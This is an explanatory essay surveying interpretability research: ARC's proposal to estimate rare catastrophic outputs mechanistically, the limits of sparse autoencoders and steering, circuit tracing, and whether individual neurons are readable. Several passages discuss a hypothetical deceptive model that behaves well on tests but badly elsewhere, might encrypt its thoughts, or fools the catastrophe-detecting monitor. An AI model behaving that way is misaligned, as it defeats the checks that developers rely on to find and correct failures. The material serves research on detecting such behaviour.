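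By the standards of most interpretability research, this would look like a success. The team identified features, traced how they combine, and used them to build a more accurate network. Surprise accounting is a much harder standard to meet. ARC says that even matching sampling on this network, a lower standard, would be a major breakthrough, and it has set that as a public challenge. The suggested way to score a method is to add enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy, then average the method's performance over many altered versions, so entrants can't succeed by writing down 95.3%.

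Martin Keane, one of the readers who took up the challenge, found that setting all but the two largest inputs to zero raised the network's accuracy to 100%, which suggests that the other eight numbers cause its mistakes. Disabling almost any neuron hurt accuracy badly. Keane also found that the network's memory follows a spiral path as it reads the list, and that the angle the memory has reached indicates a position. A correction about a quarter of the size helps the network determine which of the two largest numbers came first.

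Another reader described the activations of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 using the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and how long ago the largest had appeared. The description fit well, but the reader called it far from a complete explanation. Someone replying to Keane asked for the remaining step, which was to turn the argument into an estimate of the network's accuracy by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step. With that pattern fixed, the network becomes a series of linear calculations, and a few directions account for most of the variation in its scores. This further explained how the network works but didn't provide a method for estimating its accuracy, and nobody appears to have published one that meets the challenge since.

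ARC thinks this shows how far the field is from its goal. Large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so anyone who hopes to understand such a model fully should be able to understand these networks first. ARC thinks ambitious researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. The argument is persuasive about complete understanding, but it doesn't apply to someone who wants to know why a model refused a request, because that question may have a good answer even if most of the model isn't understood.

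### Keeping up with sampling

ARC now focuses less on full understanding than on matching sampling, which it considers easier and more useful. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains how this could help with safety. Suppose developers had a program that could tell whether any output of a model was catastrophic. They could train the model to make catastrophes less likely, but they would first have to know how likely catastrophes were. If a catastrophe occurs once in 10¹⁸ inputs, finding one by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

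Someone who understood the model's structure could estimate the chance of a rare catastrophe with far fewer runs than direct sampling would need. Suppose the catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million. About three million runs are enough to estimate the three chances separately, and multiplying them gives one in 10¹⁸. This estimate depends on the conditions being independent. Three million runs would probably never include the event that could disprove that, so the claim of independence has to come from understanding how the model works.

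ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a good enough explanation of a network always lets a mechanistic method estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling. The estimator receives the network's weights, an explanation not much longer than the weights, and a target precision ε. It may take about as long as running the network 1/ε² times. Its squared error must be no greater than ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what sampling would achieve in that time. For ε = 0.01, the estimator gets about as much time as 10,000 runs would take, and its typical error can be at most 1% of the output's standard deviation.

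As it stands, the explanation could cheat by simply containing the answer. ARC therefore divides each input into two parts, a context c and a remainder x. The estimator has to give the network's average output over all x for a context chosen at random:

average over c of (estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance over x

There are far too many contexts for a short explanation to list the answer to each.

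The estimator must also be mechanistic, a condition ARC has not managed to define formally. Its researchers give the example of a network that outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs checked, out of about a million possible inputs. A sampling method would estimate an average output of 1. If the only available explanation suggests an average of 0, a mechanistic estimator should answer about 0.0001, because it counts the 100 outputs it has checked but does not generalize from them to the rest. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, but the estimator may not rely on that explanation until someone supplies it.

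This rule makes sense if the network might be deceptive, though it otherwise looks like a perverse way to treat good evidence. A deceptive model could behave well on every test and badly elsewhere, so tests would be a poor guide to its behavior on other inputs. Mike Winer of ARC, giving a personal view, extends the rule to every part of a model. Under his version, if two neurons are correlated in 100 samples, a mechanistic method may not assume that they are correlated in general.

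The case for the principle is more an intuition than an argument. Suppose a network takes 100 yes-or-no inputs and its average output is 0.49, when simple reasoning would lead us to expect 0.5. With so many possible inputs, a gap that large can't be an accident, so ARC expects a structural reason. Perhaps only the first ten inputs affect the output. Given an explanation that identifies those ten, the estimator could check all 1,024 combinations of them and get the exact average. Sampling would need about 10,000 runs just to detect the gap. But if the estimator had time for only 512 combinations, it would do only slightly better than sampling. This is why the principle is that the estimator can match sampling in every case, not that it can beat it.

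The conjecture is very bold. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that it would let someone estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of each program's strategy, without playing any games.

### Wide networks with random weights

Wu and colleagues showed in May 2026 that mechanistic estimates can beat sampling by a wide margin in one well-behaved case. They studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The weights were random, as they are before training. They estimated each network's average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve.

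A single neuron shows why calculation can beat sampling. If its total before the ReLU follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average after the ReLU is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Sampling would take some 3,400 draws to get within about 0.01 of that.

In a whole network, the totals only roughly follow bell curves, and they are related to one another. Wu and colleagues describe each layer by its cumulants. The first cumulants are the averages, and the second are the variances and covariances, which measure how pairs of neurons vary together. The third and higher cumulants measure how far the activations depart from a bell curve. The algorithm starts with the input's cumulants, which the researchers know exactly, and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. It returns the average output without running the network on any input.

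Tracking more cumulants takes more computation and gives a more accurate answer. If the algorithm tracks them up to third order, doubling the width of a sufficiently wide network cuts the squared error about eightfold. For a network of fixed depth and width n, the researchers proved that their best version needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same error, provided the network is wide enough and the target error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and they tested ReLU experimentally.

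The experiments used networks up to 256 neurons wide. At that width, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants began to do worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithms are often slower than sampling, according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, because the researchers did not seriously try to optimise them for real hardware.

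The results for rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues changed the network so that its output recorded whether a value had passed a high threshold. With 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing a probability of zero once the event is rarer than one in 5,695. With about the same computation, their algorithm had a relative error below 30% even for events 100 times rarer, roughly one in 570,000. An estimate like this could let developers train a model to avoid a disaster that had never occurred in training. So far, the researchers have only used their method to train an 8-neuron-wide network to imitate a 16-neuron-wide one with random weights, and ordinary training did this slightly more efficiently.

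### What training changes

Random networks are easier because nothing has coordinated their weights. Each neuron adds up many weakly related terms, so its sum tends towards a bell curve. Departures from that curve are mostly small and of low order, so the algorithm can ignore the higher-order ones.

Training could coordinate ten neurons so that any nine look unrelated while all ten together determine whether the model lies. Averages and covariances would not reveal this. A layer of 256 neurons contains more than 10¹⁷ groups of ten, so no algorithm could track them all, and any algorithm would need information about which groups matter. ARC hopes to supply this information as "advice" that researchers would update with every training step. It compares the plan to a proof by induction, with the random network as the base case and each training step as the inductive step. The base case is partly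 done, and ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder.

One reason to follow the training is that the finished weights might not be enough to understand a model. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody with realistic computing power could learn anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. Winer points out that if someone could scramble a model's weights this way, analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case. This also weakens the hope that complete reverse engineering could expose a model that encrypts its thoughts, since it might be infeasible to find out how to decode them. ARC therefore plans to record each piece of structure as training adds it.

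Winer acknowledges that ARC has no general way to describe structure and lacks "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". Winer would consider continued failure to understand simple examples "a huge red flag". Real inputs are also a problem, because nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often people will ask it about homework. Winer would allow researchers to learn that from samples because nothing has shaped the world's data to mislead them, whereas training may have shaped the model to look good to its developers.

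ARC describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'", because people may be unable to read the explanations it seeks. ARC thinks most networks are probably far too complicated for humans to understand fully, and it expects that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as unreadable. An algorithm would take the explanation as input and return a number, such as the probability of a catastrophe.

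If no person has to understand the model, it no longer matters that nobody can hold all of its detail. But people would get an answer they could not follow, which is part of what Olah disliked about automated interpretability. They would have to trust the algorithm and the definition of catastrophe it was given. Olah's worry about a faulty auditor applies less here, because mathematicians could in principle prove how large an estimator's errors are. The program that recognises catastrophes is a weaker point, since ARC suggests building it from AI models and admits that a cleverer model might fool it.

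ARC's goal is also less all-or-nothing than its definition of full understanding suggests. ARC says it cares more about estimating rare failures than about understanding for its own sake, and that partial success could bring practical benefits. A method that estimated only some kinds of failure well would leave most of a model unexplained but still meet Nanda and colleagues' demand for practical results.

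## What taking trained models apart has achieved

ARC's researchers could not fully explain a trained network with 432 parameters. Most interpretability researchers work on language models that have billions of parameters and were not designed to be interpretable. They try to split these models into parts that a person can understand, and their best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

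### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE's encoder turns the activations at one point in a model, x, into a much longer list, z, which gives a strength for each dictionary entry. Its decoder uses those strengths to make x̂, a copy of x. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write the quantity that training tries to reduce as:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the squared distance between the activations and the copy. In the second term, ‖z‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in z, and λ is the amount each one adds to the loss.

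The earlier example of three features in a plane shows the effect of this penalty. Suppose feature 1 is active at strength 1 and feature 2 at strength 0.2, so the stored point is about (0.9, 0.17). An SAE that uses both entries can copy the point exactly, with a penalty of 2λ. If it uses only the first entry, at strength 0.9, it leaves a squared error of 0.03, for a total of 0.03 + λ. With λ at 0.05, the totals are 0.10 and 0.08, so training favours leaving out the weak feature. Some of the reconstruction error therefore comes from penalising longer descriptions. A low enough λ would keep the weak feature, but the SAE would then use more entries at once and its descriptions would be harder to read.

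Training an SAE needs no labels, so researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team took up SAEs hoping to get a readable version of any activation, which would have made much other interpretability work far easier. The more ambitious hope was that an SAE's dictionary would list the concepts the model itself uses.

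### What larger dictionaries leave out

So far, larger dictionaries have produced neither the small error nor the stable list of features that we would expect if they were converging on the model's own concepts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained close relatives of SAEs with between 300,000 and 10 million features on a small 18-layer language model. More features helped a lot, but with diminishing returns. With the largest set of features in place of its neurons, the model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of the test prompts. The test was demanding because it excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence.

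Larger dictionaries can also split concepts into narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found only features that covered some of the prompts, and these became narrower as the dictionary grew. A broader feature can also stop responding to cases that a narrow one covers, so that it represents something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles".

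In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used a second SAE to break down dictionary entries. It split an "Einstein" entry into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". All four descriptions are reasonable, but someone who wants a complete list of the model's features needs a reason to stop at one level of detail. Leask and colleagues recommend either looking for basic units with another method or choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

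### A test on unfamiliar prompts

In 2024, Nanda's team helped develop SAEs that reproduced activations more accurately with the same number of active entries. To test whether SAEs were useful, the team chose a practical task on which it thought a good SAE should help. Smith and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with about nine billion parameters. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activations, so it can also pick up accidental patterns in its training data. The researchers reasoned that a probe restricted to a few meaningful SAE entries would be less able to do this and would work better on unfamiliar prompts.

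The probes' training set contained 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, such as an instruction to play a character, and some dangerous-looking text came with a harmless instruction, such as to count its words. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless instructions that were absent from the training set.

The researchers scored each probe by AUROC, which measures how often it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on its training data and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single SAE entry could not fit the training data. With about 20 entries, a probe did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs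 further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's copy of the activations. Using the copy instead of the original activations lowered the probe's score by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar prompts, the probe would put about one pair in 20 in the wrong order, compared with at most one in 1,000 with the original activations. The copy lacked information about harmful intent that a simple weighted sum could use.

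The result is strong evidence about how useful the SAE was on this task, but weaker evidence about how the model represents concepts. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE dictionary would do badly. The dictionary used may also lack some relevant concepts, or contain accidental patterns as well as real ones. Smith and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations, and afterwards doubted whether an ideal SAE should have been expected to win.

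The SAEs did help the team find accidental patterns in the data. One of the entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental patterns before the main comparison, which helped the ordinary probe too. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also identify such patterns, and that their SAE probes did not consistently beat ordinary ones on a wide variety of datasets.

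*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* suggests that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to practical usefulness. It also reports that promising early results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough method for comparison, although they "really wanted SAEs to win". Two of the researchers, Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, also worked on the DeepMind study, so the two results are not fully independent.

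### Steering against simple baselines

A group based mainly at Stanford independently reached a similar conclusion. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether different methods could detect a concept in text and make a model write about it. The team sampled 500 concepts from the labels in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Methods that needed examples got 144 per concept.

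For steering, a language model gave each response three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The final score was their harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low scores. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a 0 on any of the three makes the final score 0.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
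| LoRA, a low-cost form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE entry with its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE entry chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

The SAEs did poorly partly because of their labels. When the researchers used the examples to choose the best entry for each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words worked almost as well, and the better choice did not improve steering. Most other methods that change activations also steered badly. A linear probe was excellent at detection but steered worse than the SAEs. AxBench therefore casts as much doubt on steering vectors in general as on SAEs.

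Defenders of SAEs replied that the benchmark had used the wrong entries. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each entry an input score and an output score. The input score measures how well the words associated with an entry match the text that activates it. The output score measures how well those words match the text the model produces when researchers amplify the entry. An entry might respond reliably to text about baseball without making the model write about baseball. Entries with high output scores steered the model much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective.

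Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled the entries using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own questions. They labelled an entry "baseball" if it was active mostly on posts with that tag. They kept the 50 best matches from each forum and chose a steering strength for each match. On several forums, steering with these entries worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still not as well as prompting.

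This shows that the dictionary contains some good steering directions, but not that it has one for whatever concept a user wants, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the best matches, while AxBench had used a random sample. When they scored 100 random entries with the old labels, the results were about as poor as before. They also found that filtering by output score helped only modestly, so the score may matter less than the earlier study suggested. They don't recommend this kind of steering for products and describe it as "controlled damage" to the model.

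Researchers are still working out how to choose which entries to steer with. Goel and colleagues report that an entry's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer the model. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the usual statistical rankings do not pick the best set, and that entries pointing in nearly the same direction as a probe can steer about as well as the top-ranked ones. But finding entries with a probe requires knowing the concept beforehand, which removes much of the reason for using an SAE.

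*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) makes the most persuasive defence of SAEs. It accepts that they may be worse at acting on known concepts and points out that the negative results all come from such tasks. Researchers who don't know what they are looking for can't train a probe for it. An SAE might show them, for example, that a model predicting health outcomes relies on a detail nobody had thought to check. Nanda's team also values SAEs for discovery, but recommends building a dataset instead once there is something definite to study.

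### When a model makes up for lost parts

Self-repair complicates the obvious way to find out what a part does, which is to disable it and see what changes.

Suppose attention head A adds 3 points to the score of the right answer and head B adds nothing. When researchers disable A, the input to B changes and B adds 2.5 points. The score falls by only 0.5, so A looks unimportant even though it had supplied all 3 points. Disabling B alone changes nothing. Researchers see the full loss of 3 points only when they disable both heads. A model with 1,000 heads has almost 500,000 pairs to test and more than 166 million groups of three.

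The experiment correctly measures what the model loses without A, but this differs from what A contributes when the model runs normally. Explaining the model requires knowing A's normal contribution, but a developer who wants to stop a behaviour will find the experiment's result more useful, because it shows that disabling A won't be enough.

Backup routes can also produce rival explanations. If either of two routes is enough to produce an answer, one researcher may disable everything except the first and find that the model still works, while another may find the same with the second. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistical standards, calls this overdetermination and considers it a major reason why causal experiments can support incompatible explanations. It recommends more specific interventions, such as replacing a part's activations with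 those from another input. These distinguish between explanations better than disabling parts does, but nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the routes.

### Tracing a model's steps

Anthropic's circuit tracing, published in March 2025, is the most detailed attempt so far to follow a computation through a large language model. It replaces neurons with features from a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder predicts a block of neurons' output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs the same activations it receives. Each feature in the cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can add to the output of every later block. The team used 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

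Ameisen and colleagues then build a diagram called an attribution graph for one prompt and one output token. They start with a version of the model that uses transcoder features in place of neurons. They copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and hold them fixed. They add whatever the features fail to reproduce as separate "error nodes". On this prompt, the rebuilt model then gives exactly the same output as the original.

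The graph has an arrow from one feature to another wherever the first directly affects the second. The size of the arrow is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight connecting them. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a connecting weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, the arrow's size is 1. All the arrows into a feature add up to its total input, so the graph accounts for every active feature in terms of earlier features, tokens and errors. Full graphs can have millions of arrows. The researchers typically remove nine-tenths of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, and group similar features by hand.

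The graph describes the rebuilt model, and the original might reach the same answer in a different way. So the researchers treat the graph as a set of hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the line break, before the second line began, although they had expected the model to settle on a rhyme only at the end of the line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". In another test, they could steer the final word only by intervening at the line break.

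This is good evidence that the model sometimes plans ahead, because the intervention changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have failed to capture the plan. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes planning circuits in other language models similar to those in Haiku, so the finding doesn't seem to be specific to one model.

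Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. Even in those cases, they say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The estimate is a rough personal judgement about prompts the researchers chose themselves, so it doesn't measure how much of the model they explained.

Many of the failures had identifiable causes. The method holds attention patterns fixed, so if an earlier sentence mentions Aunt Sally and the prompt ends with "Aunt", the graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier sentence but not why the model attended to it. When the model refused a garbled request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the reason for the refusal.

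Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) dealt with part of the attention problem in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* by adding explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. Researchers can now study cases like Aunt Sally, which the first graphs left out entirely. Others have begun splitting up a model's weights instead of its activations, to find pieces that each carry out a small part of the computation. A new count on Anthropic's original prompts would show how much such additions improve on the success rate of a quarter.

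### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and that its methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

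In the simplest demonstration, the researchers gave the language model BERT random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some summaries of the activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe trained on the activations predicted this better than chance.

The correlations are easy to deal with. Someone who checks 100 unrelated quantities at the usual 5% threshold should expect about five false findings, and standard corrections remove most of them. The probe's success is harder to deal with because it may be real. A network with random weights still produces different activations for "dreadful" and "delightful", so a probe can learn to tell them apart even though the network has not computed anything about sentiment. Other researchers have found SAE features that look readable in random language models, and many incompatible circuits in small random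 networks.

The main control is to run the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If a probe reaches 85% accuracy on the trained network and 80% on random copies, training accounts for only five percentage points. If the trained network beats all of 20 random copies, the probability of that happening by chance is at most one in 21, just under 5%. Researchers can also randomise a single block, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained version, depending on which alternative explanation they want to rule out. The paper recommends reporting how much an explanation leaves out, how much it varies between runs, and any other explanations that fit equally well. Most of this requires no retraining, so it is practical for large models too.

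The criticism also applies to practical benchmarks. On AxBench, counting words detected concepts almost as well as the best methods did, so a high score is weak evidence of what the model has computed. The criticism applies less to the rhyme experiment, because a random network can't write couplets and the researchers changed the ending by changing the plan. However, the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations that fit the results. None of this implies that trained networks lack structure, but it makes a plausible-looking feature or circuit much weaker evidence by itself.

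### A messy tail or immature methods?

Nanda's team suggests the record is mixed because networks have a core that people can understand and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Rhyme planning would belong to the core. The tail might contain vast numbers of small adjustments for particular phrases, which could only be described by listing them.

Suppose a model with such a tail uses a million rules, and the second most important contributes half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The top 1,000 rules then account for about 52% of the total, the top 10,000 for 68% and the top 100,000 for 84%. Each tenfold increase in the number of rules adds about 16 percentage points. Researchers' early results would look very promising, but the final 16% would require another 900,000 rules.

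Researchers who aim for complete understanding can reply that the tools are immature. Lindsey and colleagues called their method a stepping stone and did not expect transcoders to be the best way to divide a model in the long run. If the tools divide a model in the wrong places, an orderly computation will look disordered.

The evidence supports both readings. A messy tail would produce the diminishing returns seen with larger dictionaries. Lindsey and colleagues also say their most consistent finding was "massive complexity", even in simple contexts, and that the model uses several routes to an answer on almost every prompt. For instance, when Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, it works out "Texas" and also uses a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

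But some of what the tools miss clearly has a simple structure. DeepMind's SAEs lost information about harmful intent that a linear probe could use. Changes of method have also helped when larger dictionaries gave diminishing returns. Ameisen and colleagues graphed one prompt with two kinds of features, using 10 million of each. When each feature could write only to its own layer, features accounted for 37% of the influence on the output and errors for the rest. When features could write to all later layers, their share rose to 61%. Some of this gain may be misleading, because features that write to many layers can skip steps the model takes. In another example, a chain of seven steps about Copenhagen shrank to features in the first layer.

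Researchers could separate the two readings by fixing the length of an explanation and tracking how much successive methods leave unexplained on new prompts. If new methods keep finding short explanations for what older ones missed, the problem was in the older methods. If very different methods all stop improving at about the same level and leave the same cases unexplained, a messy tail becomes much more likely. Researchers would also need to run every method on random networks.

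They would also need to know whether a method would show disorder in a network that has it. They could train a network, perhaps a purpose-built sparse model whose circuits are easier to trace, on one simple rule and thousands of arbitrary exceptions. A trustworthy method should find the rule and leave the exceptions as a list. If it instead produced tidy features that seemed to explain the exceptions, then finding tidy features in a language model with the same method would be little evidence that the model is orderly.

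## Whether neurons can be read, and whether models can be built to be readable

Sparse autoencoders may divide a model into the wrong parts, so two recent proposals go back to the network's own neurons. Nick Cammarata argues that most neurons in ordinary language models already do something a person can name, and that the field was wrong to give up on them. Gao's team at OpenAI changed the training so that each neuron connects to only a few others. Neither approach has explained a whole language model, but both give people who want complete understanding new reasons to think it is possible.

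### The neuron for cats and cars

In 2023, interpreting neurons looked close to hopeless. Researchers at Anthropic rated neurons in a small one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. That year, Cammarata also started a project at OpenAI in which a language model wrote explanations of neurons. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

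Superposition seemed to explain why. If unrelated things share a neuron, knowing one of them tells a researcher almost nothing about the others. Cammarata accepted this explanation for years but now thinks it was wrong for InceptionV1, the image model that supplied the field's best-known examples. He thinks the neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars was responding to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting on the essay.

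The two accounts make different predictions. If the neuron detects a V shape, a V-shaped collar should activate it and a cat seen from behind should not. If the network put cats and cars together arbitrarily, the collar should have no effect. But a later layer can't identify a cat from a V-shape detector alone, so explaining how the model recognises cats requires finding out what else that layer uses.

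Cammarata also withdraws the field's original example of superposition, a circuit he and Olah found in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and he and Olah assumed the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to recover. He now says no later neuron recovers it. He never saw another circuit like it, and to his knowledge nobody has published one.

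His best evidence comes from retraining the model. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, which he blames on design problems that overloaded the later layers and on weak tools that made the result look worse. When he retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with design improvements that are now standard, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons forced unrelated things to share them, the smallest versions should have had the most shared neurons. Instead they had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger version had several for particular kinds of car.

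This is a good test because it varies what superposition is supposed to depend on. But it covers only one family of image models, and Elhage and colleagues did get small networks to store unrelated features on top of each other when the features were rare enough. The retrained models show that a network can work without superposition, but not whether language models do.

### From image models to language models

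Neurons in current language models usually calculate two weighted sums, pass one through a function that acts as a gate, and multiply the result by the other. Unlike a simple neuron with a cut-off at zero, this kind can have a positive or negative activation when the gate is open, so it either adds its fixed list of numbers to the model's running total or subtracts it. Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides separately and calls them poles.

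In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model from China with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata and his colleagues estimate that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and the remaining 2–4% are not yet understood. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and therefore about 3.3 million poles, so that remainder comes to between 65,000 and 130,000 poles. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

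The offshoots account for most of what still looks like a mixture. Cammarata calls the process behind them recursive generalization and compares it to a branch growing smaller branches. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic because they hadn't seen how each use led to the next during training.

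The idea is plausible, but it needs a strict test. People can find a chain of associations between almost any two things, and a researcher who looks for one after seeing the examples will seldom fail. The idea would be more convincing if researchers could predict a neuron's next offshoot before it appeared, or if blind raters found such chains much more often in real neurons' examples than in random sets.

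Cammarata acknowledges how much the percentages depend on choices like these. The number of jobs rises if researchers count weak activations as well as strong ones. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Flaws in the tools can also make a neuron seem to have extra jobs. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's activations seemed unrelated because the tool used only the preceding text and missed that the next word was "boat". When he counts only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons he has examined closely are not arbitrary mixtures, but those samples are small. He included an overall figure mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

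He calls the whole essay a working hypothesis. According to *Media Monitor*, he thinks some readers have taken his claims too far, doesn't regard the work as a full solution, and considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

### Naming a neuron and predicting it

Much of the argument about the essay comes from treating three claims as one: that something describable activates a neuron, that the description predicts the neuron's activity, and that all the descriptions together explain what the model does. The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the last.

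A description of what activates a neuron can miss what the neuron does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that activates on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John", although its inputs alone make it seem to have two unrelated jobs. An existing automatic description of the neuron, based on when it activates, doesn't mention John.

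Shone and Dunlap therefore looked at what neurons contribute to the output, using the J-lens to turn each contribution into words. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. So for any particular token there is seldom much doubt about what a neuron is adding, though the same neuron could contribute different concepts in different contexts. They also found that a contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which addresses another reason to doubt that neurons could be compared.

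*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, is the fullest test of prediction. In it, AI research agents experimented on neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote a description of each. A second model then judged from the description alone whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when distinguishing passages where the neuron fired from random text.

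That is an easy comparison, because passages that activate a neuron for Colorado are easy to tell apart from random text and much harder to tell apart from passages that activate a neuron for the Rocky Mountains. Base rates also matter. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and a judge is right 95% of the time, whether or not the neuron fires. Among 100,000 passages, the judge correctly flags 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires and wrongly flags 4,995 others, so the neuron fires in fewer than 2% of the flagged passages.

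A harder test was to predict the neuron's activation on each token. Tigges and colleagues disabled a neuron, measured how much worse the model became, and then put in activations simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the reversible damage in the range where the neuron fires strongly. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that helps with this must capture more about the neuron than a list of its known examples.

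This is much better than the results of 2023, but still some way from the test Gao proposed, in which simulated activations replace all the real ones in a layer. An error in one simulated neuron may do little harm while the others work normally, but when thousands of simulated neurons feed into one another, each starts with slightly wrong inputs and adds its own error.

### From neurons to a whole model

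Descriptions of neurons would be easier to combine if only a few neurons mattered at a time. Tigges and colleagues found some evidence of this. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero on every pass through the model, its average error rose by only 2.9% (an error of 2.00 would become about 2.06). They take this as a sign that neurons affect the model's output mainly when they fire strongly, which is also when descriptions fit best.

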